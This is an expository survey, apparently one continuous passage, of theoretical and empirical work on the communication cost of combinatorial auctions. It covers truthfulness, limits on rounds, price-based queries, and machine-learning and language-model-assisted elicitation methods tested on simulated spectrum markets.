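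For subadditive bidders, each column contains a further hard problem. Even an auctioneer who knew the right columns could secure only half of what the subadditive bidders might get from them. The best surplus is close to 3, of which 2 comes from the subadditive bidders, and the auctioneer again secures about 1. The construction works only because the problem inside a column remains hard for almost any subgroup of bidders. Otherwise the auctioneer could spread the bidders over different columns and solve an easier problem in each.

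The auctioneer can easily secure one third by finding the best allocation among the simple bidders alone and one worth at least half of the best among the subadditive bidders alone, then picking the better of the two. If there are only about log m simple bidders, the auctioneer can try every way of serving them and still secure half. Qiu and colleagues' methods also work if a single bidder with an unrestricted valuation replaces the simple bidders. Even one bidder who isn't XOS can therefore lower the guarantee for XOS bidders, so an auctioneer who relies on it has to be sure that every bidder is XOS.

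### What selfish bidders add to the communication

All these shares assume that bidders cooperate. In *The communication cost of selfishness* (2009), Fadel and Segal asked how many more bits a procedure needs if bidders follow it only when it is in their interest. Moshe Babaioff, Liad Blumrosen and Michael Schapira studied the same question in 2013.

An auction of one item shows where the extra bits come from. Two cooperative bidders with 20-bit values need only 21 bits to determine who values the item more. Bidder 1 states a value, and bidder 2 says whether theirs is higher. But to make bidder 1 honest, the auctioneer must charge bidder 1 roughly what the item is worth to bidder 2, and bidder 2's one-bit answer doesn't reveal that amount.

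Fadel and Segal prove an upper bound on the extra communication needed for any goal that suitable payments can achieve. Each bidder announces a complete plan of what they would answer in every situation, instead of answering questions in turn. The plans contain enough information to calculate the payments, but replacing a conversation of b bits can require plans of up to 2^b − 1 bits, or 1,023 bits for a 10-bit conversation.

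The increase can be this large even if honesty has to be each bidder's best choice only given their beliefs about others. In Fadel and Segal's example, a manager has a private goal and an expert knows how to achieve each possible goal. If the manager names the goal first, the expert can give a short answer, but can also twist it to suit their own interests. To keep the expert honest, the manager has to hide the goal, so the expert must describe nearly everything they know.

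A different requirement is an ex post equilibrium, in which honesty is each bidder's best choice whatever the others' valuations are, as long as the others are honest too. Fadel and Segal found no large increase in communication in this case, though Qiu reports that later work found one for some other goals. For efficient allocations the increase is small, because the auctioneer can pay each bidder the sum of the others' reported values. If the auctioneer wants VCG payments instead, Lahaie and Parkes found that verifying them takes no extra numbers in a single-item auction. With several units of each item, verifying them can multiply the communication by roughly the number of bidders.

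### Truthful auctions that settle for less

Those payments can fail to make honesty the best strategy when the auction is only approximately efficient. In the greedy auction with two items, bidder 1 gets A, which it values at 1.01, and bidder 2 gets nothing. If the auctioneer pays each bidder the others' reported values, bidder 1 does better by reporting that A is worthless, because it then gets B, worth 1, plus a payment of 1 for bidder 2's value. The lie raises the surplus in this example, but the greedy guarantee does not cover the case where every bidder looks for profitable lies.

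The best known deterministic truthful auctions avoid this by limiting the possible allocations before anyone bids. The auctioneer fixes a list of allocations, finds the best one exactly, and charges VCG payments. Bidders can't gain by lying, because the auction is fully efficient within its list. Economists call such an auction maximal-in-range.

For example, the auctioneer could group 1,024 items into ten packages and ask every bidder to value all 1,023 combinations of packages. A single fixed grouping can suit the bidders poorly, so *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) uses many random groupings at once. With enough groupings of k packages each, any k items are in k different packages in at least one grouping. The auctioneer can therefore allocate the k most important items in the best way, which secures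 a share of order k/m. Polynomial communication allows k to be about log m. The auction needs only value queries, so it also reaches the limit for value queries.

For subadditive, XOS and submodular valuations, a more elaborate list guarantees a share of order √(log m/m). Qiu and Weinberg prove that no maximal-in-range auction with polynomial communication can guarantee a larger share for unrestricted valuations, or a much larger one for the narrower classes. Ignoring constants, requiring truthfulness with 1,024 items lowers the guaranteed share from about 3 per cent to 1 per cent for unrestricted valuations, and from 63 to 10 per cent for XOS ones.

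Other kinds of truthful auction might do better, and the proven limits on them are much weaker. With two XOS bidders and polynomial communication, cooperation can guarantee 3/4 of the surplus, but no truthful auction can guarantee more than 3/4 − 1/240. For subadditive bidders together with bidders who each want one bundle, deterministic truthful auctions can't guarantee more than 1/(1 + √3), or 36.6 per cent. Cooperation can guarantee one half when there are few bidders, so in that case requiring truthfulness lowers the guarantee. With many bidders, Qiu and colleagues' result means that even cooperation can't guarantee more than one third, so the 36.6 per cent limit doesn't show whether truthfulness lowers the guarantee further.

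### When honesty must pay whatever others do

A dominant strategy is a stronger requirement than an ex post equilibrium, because following the rules must be best for a bidder however the others behave, not only when they are honest. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) studies this requirement in settings that are easy without it, including substitutes valuations. For substitutes, VCG payments make exact efficiency possible in an ex post equilibrium with little communication, but achieving it in dominant strategies takes exponential communication.

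The difficulty is that bidders can react to each other's messages. Suppose bidder 1 speaks first and the honest message is Y. Bidder 2 might spitefully plan to bid normally after message X but drive up the price after Y. Bidder 1 then does better by sending X. To prevent this, the auction must either guarantee bidder 1 a good result after Y whatever bidder 2 does, or stop bidder 2 from reacting to the message. Both options limit how much the auction can use early answers to choose later questions, which is the main advantage of having several rounds.

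Qiu's paper of October 2026 shows that giving up a little surplus doesn't solve the problem. The result covers deterministic auctions with polynomial communication that never pay bidders and never leave an honest bidder with a loss. The table compares the paper's limits with what is possible under weaker requirements, leaving out constants.

| Valuations | Cooperative bidders | Best known deterministic auction with an ex post equilibrium | Upper limit with dominant strategies |
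|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 1 | 1 | (log m/m)^(1/7) |
| XOS | 63.2% | √(log m/m) | (log m/m)^(1/5) |
| Unrestricted | 1/√m | log m/m | log m/m |

The limit for substitutes falls slowly, and the formula still gives about a fifth at a million items. But the limit tends to zero, even though one price per item can support a fully efficient allocation in this class. For unrestricted valuations, the limit is exact up to a constant because Qiu and Weinberg's auction also has dominant strategies.

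Randomised auctions can guarantee more than deterministic ones. For XOS valuations, a randomised auction with dominant strategies secures a share of order 1/(log log m)², far above the deterministic limit when m is very large. For two submodular bidders, Qiu describes a randomised auction that secures 61.8 per cent, the first truthful one with polynomial communication to beat one half. It gives away some of the items at random. For each remaining item, both bidders state how much it would add to what they have. The bidder who states more may buy it at the other's figure, and each then buys whichever of their permitted items they like best at those prices. The sale works well when valuations are close to additive, and the random allocation works well otherwise. Even here, guaranteeing 99.99 per cent with dominant strategies takes exponential communication for two bidders with substitutes valuations.

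Qiu points out that, for unrestricted valuations, the log m/m limit applies to any deterministic truthful auction that has dominant strategies, is maximal-in-range, uses only value queries, or runs in polynomial time. Nobody has shown that an auction with none of these properties must do worse than cooperative bidders can.

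## Auctions limited to a few rounds, 2014 to 2026

An auction can use few bits and still be slow. The ellipsoid method, for example, can't compute its next trial prices until the bidders have responded to the last ones. Researchers therefore count rounds separately from bits. In each round, all bidders send a message at the same time, and then everyone sees the messages. A bidder's message can depend only on their own valuation and the messages from earlier rounds.

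One round is always enough if messages can be any length, because bidders can report their full valuations. Hurwicz had already observed that a central planner who collects all the information finishes after two exchanges, while adjusting prices may take a long time. In *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) asked what happens when messages are short. They treated this as a version of Hayek's question about planners and markets, with the planner limited to one round.

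### Bidders who don't know what is contested

In their simplest model, n bidders compete for n items. Each bidder wants one item, accepts only some of the items, and values every acceptable item at 1. The surplus is the number of bidders who get an item they accept.

Suppose there are 10,000 bidders and 10,000 items, and 200 of the items are in heavy demand. Each bidder accepts 100 of those 200, chosen at random, and one random item from the other 9,800. Bidders see only their own list of 101 items, so they can't tell which one is unpopular. The best allocation gives about 6,470 bidders an item they accept.

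If each bidder names one acceptable item at random, only about 100 of them name their unpopular item. The auctioneer can serve those bidders and sell the 200 popular items, so about 300 bidders are served in all, which yields less than 5 per cent of the best possible surplus. Before a second round, the auctioneer announces what has been sold. Each remaining bidder then has at most one acceptable item left and names it, which raises the total to about 6,400 bidders served, or 99 per cent of the best possible surplus.

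Longer messages would also solve this example, since a bidder can list all 101 items in about 1,400 bits. But a message much shorter than √n bits helps very little, even if the auctioneer knows which items are popular. If such a short message let the auctioneer identify the one unpopular item, it could also be used to test whether two large sets overlap with little communication, and Alexander Razborov had proved that no such test exists.

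One-shot auctions with short messages therefore can't guarantee a share of the surplus that is of much higher order than 1/√n. They achieve that order when each bidder names a random item it finds acceptable. Randomness matters because bidders following fixed rules might all name the same item. If each of 10,000 bidders sends 14 bits, enough to name one item, no deterministic one-shot auction can guarantee more than 1.7 per cent of the surplus.

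### What each further round adds

The two-round procedure extends to any number of rounds r. In each round, every bidder without an item names a random acceptable item that is still unsold, and the auctioneer gives each named item to one of the bidders who named it. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that this secures a share of the order of

1/n^(1/(r+1)).

With a million items and two rounds, the auction can be expected to sell at least about 1 per cent of the most it could. While a bidder waits for the auctioneer to process their choice, other bidders may take items on their list. If at least 1 per cent of the items they could have named are still unsold, they have at least a 1 per cent chance of winning. Otherwise, their list of available items has shrunk by a factor of more than 100. If a bidder still has an acceptable item left after two such reductions, their original list had at least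 10,000 items and nearly all of them have been sold, which is about 1 per cent of the most the auction could sell. If the losing bidders have no acceptable items left, the items they would have received in the best allocation have all gone to others, so the auction has sold at least that many.

Getting close to the full surplus takes more rounds and a procedure that uses prices. All prices start at zero. In each round, every bidder without an item picks at random among the cheapest items they would accept, provided the price is below 1. Each item picked goes to one of the bidders who picked it, even if someone else already held it, and its price rises by δ. For any fixed δ, the number of rounds needed grows only with log n. An auction that questions bidders one at a time can need on the order of n/δ steps.

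The random choice is again essential, because if many bidders name the same item, only one price rises in that round. When bidders choose at random, each bidder either has a good chance of getting an item or finds that rivals have taken at least half of its cheapest options. Neither can happen very often, because prices can't rise above about 1 and a bidder's list of cheapest options can be halved only about log n times at each price.

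### One round for bidders who want bundles

When bidders want bundles, it is no longer practical for them to report their full valuations. With no limit on rounds, polynomial communication can still guarantee half of the maximum surplus for subadditive valuations. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that a one-shot auction with polynomial communication can't guarantee a share above the order of 1/m^(1/4) for m items, even for XOS valuations.

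Their best one-shot procedure secures about 1/m^(1/3) of the maximum surplus, up to logarithmic factors. Each bidder lists bundles of the same size that have no items in common and are worth a fixed amount per item, adding bundles until the unlisted items can't form another of this kind. The list must then cover a large part of whatever the bidder would get in the best allocation, because otherwise the uncovered items could form another bundle. Since the bundles don't overlap, each list contains at most m of them. The bidder makes a list for each of several bundle sizes and values per item, and the auctioneer uses the version that yields the most surplus.

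This does better than asking bidders for compressed versions of their valuations. Descriptions of polynomial length are off by a factor of about √m for some subadditive valuations, so an auctioneer relying on them could guarantee only about 1/√m of the optimal welfare.

Over r rounds, bidders can report new bundles from the items that remain. The auctioneer gives a bidder the rest of a reported bundle if a large enough fraction of it is unsold. The guaranteed share is of the order of

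1/(r · m^(1/(r+1))),

divided by a further factor of up to log³ m. With a million items that factor is about 8,000, so the formula describes how the guarantee grows and promises nothing useful for an auction of that size. With about log m rounds, the share falls only as a power of log m.

One-shot auctions can do much better if bidders' valuations are independent. Dobzinski and colleagues cite a theorem by Michal Feldman, Hu Fu, Nick Gravin and Brendan Lucier about subadditive bidders whose valuations come independently from known probability distributions. Each bidder makes one bid per item, the highest bid for each item wins, and the auction secures half of the expected surplus. The lower bounds depend on correlation between bidders' valuations. In the example with 10,000 bidders, one round fails because everyone's list draws on the same 200 popular items and no bidder knows it.

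### Lower bounds for several rounds

Alon, Nisan and colleagues (2015), in *Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction*, proved the first limit on what several rounds can achieve for bidders who each want one item. Their proof divides the bidders into groups. Each group has its own block of items, which could serve all its members, but each member also accepts items in many decoy blocks that all the groups share. A bidder can't tell the group's own block from the decoys, so the first round reveals little beyond which block is the group's own. Inside that block, the group faces a smaller version of the same problem with one round fewer.

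Repeating this construction shows that r rounds of short messages can't guarantee a share above the order of 1/n^(1/5^(r+1)), so guaranteeing any constant share, such as a tenth, takes at least on the order of log log n rounds. The bound is extremely weak at realistic sizes because each added round raises the size of the example to the fifth power. With the constant in the proof, it doesn't limit even one-round auctions until there are about 3 × 10^17 bidders.

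Assadi (2017), in *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction*, obtained a much stronger result for bundles. The one-round version can have 10,000 bidders, each with an exponentially long list of bundles of 100 items. One special bundle on each list contains only items that no other bidder wants. The other bundles come almost entirely from a pool of 10,000 items that all bidders share. Giving every bidder their special bundle would yield a surplus of 1,000,000, while the shared pool is worth at most 10,000. But no bidder knows which bundle is special. A message of b bits about a list of p bundles carries on average at most b/p bits about the special one, so short messages carry almost no information about it.

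For more rounds, Assadi replaces the special bundle with a special set of items, on which a group of bidders faces the problem with one round fewer. These sets can overlap slightly, so the example grows much more slowly than Alon and colleagues' did. With polynomial communication, r rounds can't estimate the best surplus to within a factor smaller than about

m^(1/(2r+1))/r.

An auction that finds a good allocation can also estimate the surplus if it adds one round in which bidders state what their bundles are worth. A limit for estimating the surplus in r + 1 rounds therefore also applies to finding an allocation in r rounds. The table shows the resulting limits for subadditive bidders, omitting constants and logarithms. For one round, Dobzinski and colleagues proved a stronger limit.

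| Rounds | Share that a known procedure secures | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/m^(1/3) | 1/m^(1/4) |
| 2 | 1/m^(1/3) | 1/m^(1/7) |
| 3 | 1/m^(1/4) | 1/m^(1/9) |
| 4 | 1/m^(1/5) | 1/m^(1/11) |

The best approximation ratio for estimating the surplus in one round is exactly of order 1/m^(1/3). Assadi points out that if a one-shot auction can find allocations better than this, it can't determine how good they are.

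Securing any constant share of the surplus takes at least on the order of log m/log log m rounds, and so does securing a share that shrinks only as a power of log m. For the shrinking share, log m rounds are enough, so the upper and lower bounds nearly match. The gap is much wider for a constant share, because the procedures Assadi cites for securing half of the surplus use polynomially many rounds.

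Dobzinski and colleagues show that finding an exactly efficient allocation in one round takes exponential communication even for substitutes valuations, although polynomial communication is enough with more rounds. They leave open what share of the maximum welfare one round of polynomial communication can guarantee for the narrower classes of substitutes and submodular valuations.

### Price questions in few rounds

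An auctioneer might be limited to demand queries as well as to a few rounds. In Nisan's model for bidders who want one item each, a query lists all the items in order, and the bidder names the first acceptable one. Listing the items in order has the same effect as setting prices that rise down the list, because a bidder who values all acceptable items equally buys the cheapest.

Nisan's method for serving as many bidders as possible with order n^1.5 queries does not limit the number of rounds. The auctioneer first runs an auction with a price step of 1/√n, which gets within about √n bidders of the maximum. The auctioneer then uses order n queries to find a chain of swaps that serves one more bidder, and repeats this step at most about √n times.

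*Bipartite Matching with Few Rounds of Demand Queries* (Mehra, Mukhopadhyay and Shah, 2026) gives the best bounds so far for auctions with few rounds. It shows that naming random items, with about one query per bidder in each round, secures a share of order r/n^(1/(r+1)), r times the earlier guarantee. It also proves that no method of choosing the queries can guarantee a share of higher order than r/n^(1/(2r)). The table applies both formulas to a million bidders and a million items, ignoring constants.

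| Rounds | Share secured | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 30% |
| 4 | 25% | 71% |

Adding a second round helps more than asking many extra questions in the first. If the auctioneer asks each bidder 100 questions in a single round, the share rises only from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent.

The upper limit comes from an example in which items have several levels of popularity. For two rounds and a million items, about 32,000 items are acceptable to everyone, another 32,000 are acceptable to about 1,000 bidders each, and each of the rest is acceptable to one bidder on average. Most of the surplus depends on the last group. Each round of queries can reveal little more than one level of popularity, so after two rounds the auctioneer has found few matches outside the 64,000 popular items.

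The gap between the two columns may come from information that the procedure doesn't use. When a bidder names the tenth item in an order, the auctioneer also learns that the first nine are unacceptable. Mehra and colleagues don't know whether a better-designed auction could use that information.

An auction needs on the order of log n/log log n rounds to guarantee a constant share, and that many are enough for any constant share below one half. Alon and colleagues had believed that a constant share requires on the order of log n rounds, even with general messages. The new procedure disproves this for shares below one half.

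Deterministic auctions need far more rounds. With n queries per round, they need about √n rounds, up to logarithmic factors, to secure a constant share. Nisan had earlier proved a limit of about n^(1/3). For a million bidders, √n is 1,000, while log n/log log n is about 5.

### Whether general messages do better

Any answer to a demand query fits in a message of about log n bits, so general messages can do everything that demand queries can. But they don't seem to reduce the number of rounds much. Braverman and Oshman, in *A Rounds vs. Communication Tradeoff for Multi-Party Set Disjointness*, proved that auctions with short messages of any kind also need on the order of log n/log log n rounds. They describe this as a limit for any constant share of the surplus, but their formal definition requires a share close to 1, and Mehra and colleagues list it as a bound for near-optimal allocations.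 If the bound holds only for near-optimal allocations, general messages might still secure half of the surplus in fewer rounds than demand queries do.

With unlimited rounds, known methods for reaching exact efficiency need less communication when they use general messages than when they use demand queries. Mehra and colleagues cite a 2022 procedure that serves the maximum number of bidders with n bits, up to logarithmic factors. Nisan's method needs far more, n^1.5 demand queries, although a better way to choose the prices might close the gap.

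### Large price steps in a clock auction

A clock auctioneer who wants to finish quickly can raise prices in larger steps. The auction with random choices shows what this does to a guarantee. If the price step is δ, the expected number of rounds it needs is at most 4 log₂ n/δ², and it then secures at least 1 − 2δ of the surplus. With 10,000 bidders:

| Price step, as a fraction of an item's value | Bound on expected rounds | Guaranteed share |
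|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21,260 | 90% |
| 0.10 | 5,315 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 1,329 | 60% |

The proofs of these figures cover only bidders who want one item and value all acceptable items equally. Kelso and Crawford's procedure has a similar trade-off for all substitutes valuations, with a loss of at most m times the price increment. In both cases the proofs give an upper limit on the loss from large steps, and a particular auction may lose less.

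Larger steps also make each answer less informative. Suppose two bidders value an item at 11 and 19, and its price jumps from 10 to 20. Both drop out together, and the auctioneer learns only that both values lie between 10 and 20. Choosing the winner by lottery gives an expected surplus of 15 instead of 19. With steps of 1, the bidder with the lower value would have dropped out first. A single round of sealed bids would also have revealed which bidder had the higher value, so the loss here comes from the coarse prices, not the small number of rounds.

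The lower bounds on rounds apply to clock auctions too, because naming a bundle takes at most m bits and the auctioneer works out the next prices from earlier answers. No choice of price steps can therefore guarantee a constant share of the maximum surplus for all subadditive valuations in fewer than about log m/log log m rounds. This number is small compared with the length of real auctions. It is between 2 and 3 for 100 items, before constants, whereas Ziegler's simulated CC+ auctions with only nine lots took 295 rounds. The bounds suggest that a regulator who saves time with larger increments risks some surplus, but they don't measure how much a spectrum auction would lose. For bidders with complements, even small steps might not prevent the loss, because an auction with rising item prices can fail however slowly the prices rise.

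## Auctions that learn valuations from bidders' answers, 2018 to 2026

Nisan and Segal's bound applies when a bidder's value for one bundle can be unrelated to their value for a similar one. Real valuations usually come from a business plan or a coverage map, so a few values reveal something about many others. An auctioneer can therefore fit a statistical model to each bidder's answers, use it to predict the bidder's values for other bundles, and choose the next question based on those predictions.

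Lahaie and Parkes's method also estimated each bidder's valuation, but it continued until the outcome was certain to be efficient, which could take exponentially many questions. The newer auctions stop after a fixed number of questions, typically 100 per bidder, even if the allocation they have reached is not efficient.

### Asking about bundles that a bidder might win

Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2019), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, describe an auction, developed from their work of 2018, that uses only value queries:

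1. Each bidder states values for a few randomly chosen bundles.
2. The auctioneer fits a model to each bidder's answers.
3. The auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total predicted value and asks each bidder what their bundle in it is worth. If a bidder has already valued that bundle, the auctioneer looks for the best allocation that gives them a new one.
4. The auctioneer repeats steps 2 and 3 until the questions run out.
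5. The auctioneer chooses the best allocation of bundles that bidders have actually valued, and charges VCG payments based on the reported values.

The predictions affect only which questions the auction asks. A poor model leads to some wasted questions, but the auction never credits a bidder with a value that the bidder didn't state. In simulations, this auction achieved a higher surplus than the two-stage clock auction.

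Later versions use neural networks, which are functions built from layers of simple units, with weights adjusted to fit the data. An ordinary network trained on few answers may predict that an extra item makes a bundle less valuable. *Monotone-Value Neural Networks* (Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design that prevents this. Each unit adds up its inputs with weights that can't be negative, subtracts a fixed amount, and limits the result to a range from zero to some maximum. Adding an item therefore never lowers the predicted value, and the empty bundle always has a value of zero.

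One unit is enough for each bidder in the AB market. Let a and b be 1 if a bundle contains A and B respectively, and 0 otherwise. The valuations are

v₁ = 3 · min(1, max(0, a + b − 1)) and v₂ = 2 · min(1, max(0, a + b)).

The lower limit makes the items complements for bidder 1, because that bidder's unit stays at zero unless both items are present. The upper limit makes them substitutes for bidder 2.

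### Setting clock prices from predicted demand

Regulators prefer demand queries, since bidders find it hard to value arbitrary bundles. Brero, Lahaie and Seuken (2018), in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Bayesian Learning*, designed an auction that keeps a probability distribution over bidders' values, updates it after each answer and calculates the next prices from it. Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction*, objected that this method uses only part of each answer, namely that the requested bundle is worth at least its price, and that it is too slow even for medium-sized markets. Their own auction, ML-CCA, works as follows:

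1. **First answers.** The auctioneer runs 20 ordinary clock rounds, or 50 in the largest market.
2. **Training.** For each past price list, the auctioneer calculates which bundle the bidder would have chosen if the network's values were correct. If the bidder chose another, the error is the difference in predicted utility between the two bundles, and training reduces it.
3. **Pricing.** The auctioneer looks for item prices p that minimise W(p) = Σⱼ cⱼpⱼ + Σᵢ max_S [v̂ᵢ(S) − p(S)], where cⱼ is the number of copies of item j and v̂ᵢ is the predicted valuation. The first sum is the seller's revenue if everything sells, and the second is the bidders' predicted utility.
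4. **Asking.** All bidders say what they would buy at these prices. If they ask for exactly the available supply, the auction ends.
5. **Repeating.** Otherwise the auctioneer trains the networks again with the new answers. After 100 rounds, the auctioneer accepts the best compatible combination of all bids so far, and may first let bidders add sealed bids.

The training error is zero only if the network's values are consistent with every comparison that the answers imply. The answers give little information about the overall level of values, because adding the same amount to the value of every bundle a bidder might buy doesn't change which one they like best. In one test, a trained network reproduced the values of the requested bundles almost perfectly apart from a constant, which is good enough for setting prices.

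To minimise W, the auctioneer raises the price of any item whose predicted demand exceeds supply and lowers it for any item with too little demand. This resembles ordinary price adjustment, but the auctioneer can try hundreds of price lists on the networks before showing one to the bidders. The method penalises excess demand more heavily than unsold items, because the auctioneer can accept all the bids in a round if they don't overlap.

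Prices can fall from one round to the next, so Blumrosen and Nisan's results on rising prices don't apply. Soumalias and colleagues don't expect the drops to confuse bidders, because prices in their simulations soon settled near their final level.

### Why a perfect model may find no clearing prices

W is the objective of the dual linear program behind Bikhchandani and Mamer's test, with predicted values in place of true ones. If the predictions are perfect and the minimum of W is still above the highest surplus from any allocation of whole items, no item-price equilibrium exists, so further training can't produce one.

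In the AB market, the two networks above are already perfect, but the minimum is 3.50 and the best allocation is worth only 3. ML-CCA could still sell the pair to bidder 1 based on an earlier bid, for example one at 1.40 per item, so an auction can be efficient without clearing the market.

Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026), in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters in simulated auctions with 12 items and ten bidders, each of whom wants one particular bundle. They used the linear program to check whether clearing item prices existed, then counted how often two learning methods, the Bayesian method of 2018 and their own FastCombo, found such prices within 50 rounds. In FastCombo, a network trained in advance on simulated auctions sets the prices directly. The table gives percentages of 5,000 auctions of each type.

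| Type of market | Clearing prices exist | Bayesian method finds them | FastCombo finds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 72.3 | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| Paths | 97.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Regions | 96.2 | 95.5 | 94.2 |
| Scheduling | 99.9 | 98.4 | 97.6 |

In the "arbitrary" markets, the Bayesian method failed in 28.7 per cent of auctions, and in nearly all of those no equilibrium existed.

### Tests on simulated spectrum auctions

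Soumalias and colleagues compared ML-CCA with an ordinary clock auction whose prices rose by 5 per cent a round. They ran 100 auctions on each of four simulators, two modelled on 4G spectrum auctions in Britain and Canada. Bidders were truthful, and both methods had up to 100 rounds. For each method, the table gives the average surplus as a percentage of the maximum, counting only bids made on the clock, and the percentage of auctions in which the method found clearing prices.

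| Market | Items | Bidders | Surplus, ML-CCA | Surplus, ordinary clock | Cleared, ML-CCA | Cleared, ordinary clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergies | 18 | 7 | 98.2 | 90.4 | 56 | 3 |
| Local synergies | 18 | 6 | 91.6 | 82.6 | 26 | 0 |
| Single region (Britain) | 3 kinds, 29 copies | 7 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 13 | 8 |
| Many regions (Canada) | 42 kinds, 2 or 3 copies each | 10 | 93.0 | 92.4 | 0 | 0 |

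In both 18-item markets, ML-CCA did better after 50 rounds than the ordinary clock did after 100. The gain was much smaller in the Canadian market, the largest and most realistic of the four. Even when bidders added truthful sealed bids on their 100 most profitable bundles, an assumption the paper calls very unrealistic, ML-CCA reached only 93.7 per cent in that market.

The clearing rates don't show how often clearing prices existed. The 2023 paper states that they never exist in the Canadian market, but a later paper with some of the same authors says this isn't known. Because the simulator's valuations are available in full, solving the linear program for each auction would show whether clearing prices exist.

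### Adding value queries

*Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) explains why more demand queries may not help. Suppose ten identical units are for sale at a single price per unit. Bidder 1 values one or more units at 100 in total, and bidder 2 values x units at 9x + x²/25. The best allocation gives one unit to bidder 1 and nine to bidder 2, for a surplus of 184.24. But bidder 2 asks for all ten units if the price is below 9.40 and for none if it is higher. Since bidder 2 never asks for nine, an auctioneer who sells only requested bundles can't achieve a surplus above 100, or 54 per cent of the best possible. Similar examples bring this share arbitrarily close to half.

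If each unit had its own price, the auctioneer could make one of the ten too expensive and the other nine cheap. This is impossible when all units share one price, but one value query is enough to learn what nine units are worth to bidder 2.

Another weakness of demand answers is that the auctioneer counts each bid only at the price the bidder faced when making it. Suppose bidder 1 wants one item and values X at 400 and Y at 2, while bidder 2 values only X, at 1.10. Y is always priced at 1, and X is priced at 1 in the first round and 1.20 in the second. After these two rounds, the auctioneer correctly gives X to bidder 1. If X is priced at 401 in the next round, bidder 1 asks for Y instead. The auctioneer then gives Y to bidder 1 and X to bidder 2, because their bids of 1 each total more than bidder 1's bid of 1.20 for X. The surplus falls from 400 to 3.10.

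The hybrid auction in *Prices, Bids, Values* asks 40 demand queries and then up to 60 value queries. The first value query asks what each bidder's provisional bundle is worth. In the example, bidder 1 would answer 400, and no later value query could undo the good allocation. Without this question, the surplus in the Canadian market fell by 7.3 percentage points when the value queries began and took another 20 value queries to recover.

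The table shows the percentage of the maximum surplus lost, averaged over 50 auctions. BOCA, a 2023 successor to Brero, Lubin and Seuken's auction, asks bidders about the allocation with the highest optimistic estimate.

| Market | Hybrid: 40 demand, 60 value | ML-CCA: 100 demand | BOCA: 100 value | Ordinary clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergies | 0.00 | 1.77 | not given | 9.60 |
| Local synergies | 0.04 | 8.36 | 0.39 | 17.44 |
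| Single region | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Many regions | 4.81 | 6.94 | 7.77 | 7.53 |

Asking value queries before demand queries, rather than after, lowered efficiency by up to 5 percentage points. Early value queries concern random bundles, which Soumalias and colleagues compare to asking someone who wants to bake a cake what they would pay for 30 frying pans and 500 coconuts. Early demand queries show which bundles a bidder cares about, so later value queries can focus on those.

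### Prices chosen for what they reveal

ML-CCA always tries the prices that seem most likely to clear the market. Paul Tosta and colleagues show that this can waste rounds. Suppose two bidders want one item, and their values are 6 and 5 with probability 40 per cent, 4 and 3 with probability 35 per cent, or 2 and 1 with probability 25 per cent. A price of 5 has the best chance of clearing the market, but if it fails, neither bidder wants the item, and the auctioneer can't tell which of the other two cases is true. A price of 3.50 is slightly less likely to succeed, but if it fails, either both bidders want the item or neither does, so the auctioneer knows what to charge next. Starting at 3.50 takes 1.65 rounds on average, compared with 1.85 when starting at 5.

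With K possible cases, the difference can be between (K + 2)/3 rounds on average and at most about log₂ K, or 334 rounds against about ten for 1,000 cases. FastCombo learned the better opening in the one-item example. In three of the four larger markets, however, it needed more rounds than the Bayesian method, counting only auctions that every tested method cleared. Its clearer advantage in the larger markets was speed, since the Bayesian method took roughly 300 to 900 times as much computing time to choose prices.

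### Bidders who explain themselves in words

*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) puts a language model between each bidder and the auction, as a proxy that learns about the bidder's preferences in ordinary language. In the paper's experiments, the best version reached approximately efficient outcomes with a fifth as many queries as a classical learning method.

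A bidder can give the values of thousands of bundles at once with a sentence such as "lower Manhattan is essential, and each adjoining licence adds about two million". That sentence still counts as communication, so Nisan and Segal's bound implies that some valuations would need an exponentially long explanation. Proxies help when a bidder can explain its preferences easily but would find it tedious to list a value for every bundle.

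*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) reports that a language-model framework produced more valuable assignments with less mental effort from participants. It cites an earlier course-assignment system that was carefully tested before adoption to make sure that students benefited.

### Whether learning escapes the lower bound

The results above are averages over simulated bidders, so they don't contradict the lower bound. In a market with 18 items and seven bidders, as in the first simulator, 100 demand queries to each bidder yield at most 12,600 bits, at 18 bits per answer. Guaranteeing more than half of the best surplus takes at least 48,620 bits, even if only two of the bidders want anything. Every auction with this many demand queries must therefore achieve half of the best surplus or less for some valuations, whatever model it uses.

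The simulators don't generate such valuations. In the first simulator, items interact only in pairs, so at most 171 numbers describe a bidder's values for all 262,143 bundles. The British market has only 1,049 non-empty bundles, so 100 value queries cover almost a tenth of them. In the FastCombo tests, the auctioneer knows in advance which bundle each bidder wants, so ten numbers would reveal all the bidders' values.

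With enough units, a monotone-value network can represent any valuation, but the general proof uses more units than there are bundles. The Canadian market has over 10²⁰ bundles, and the networks used for it had fewer than 2,000 adjustable weights. They can predict well only if the true valuations are close to ones that networks of that size can represent.

Simulators give the auctioneer a further advantage by supplying bidders to practice on. Soumalias and colleagues chose their networks' settings separately for each type of bidder by testing the settings on bidders from the same simulator. They did not reuse these bidders in the final test, and they also tuned the ordinary clock's starting prices. A regulator has no such practice bidders and might choose settings that suit real bidders less well.

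### Incentives and real bidders

All these tests assume truthful bidders. VCG payments reward honesty only if bidders can't influence the surplus the auctioneer would achieve without them. But in a learning auction, a bidder's answers can change which questions the others receive, and so how much surplus the auctioneer finds without that bidder.

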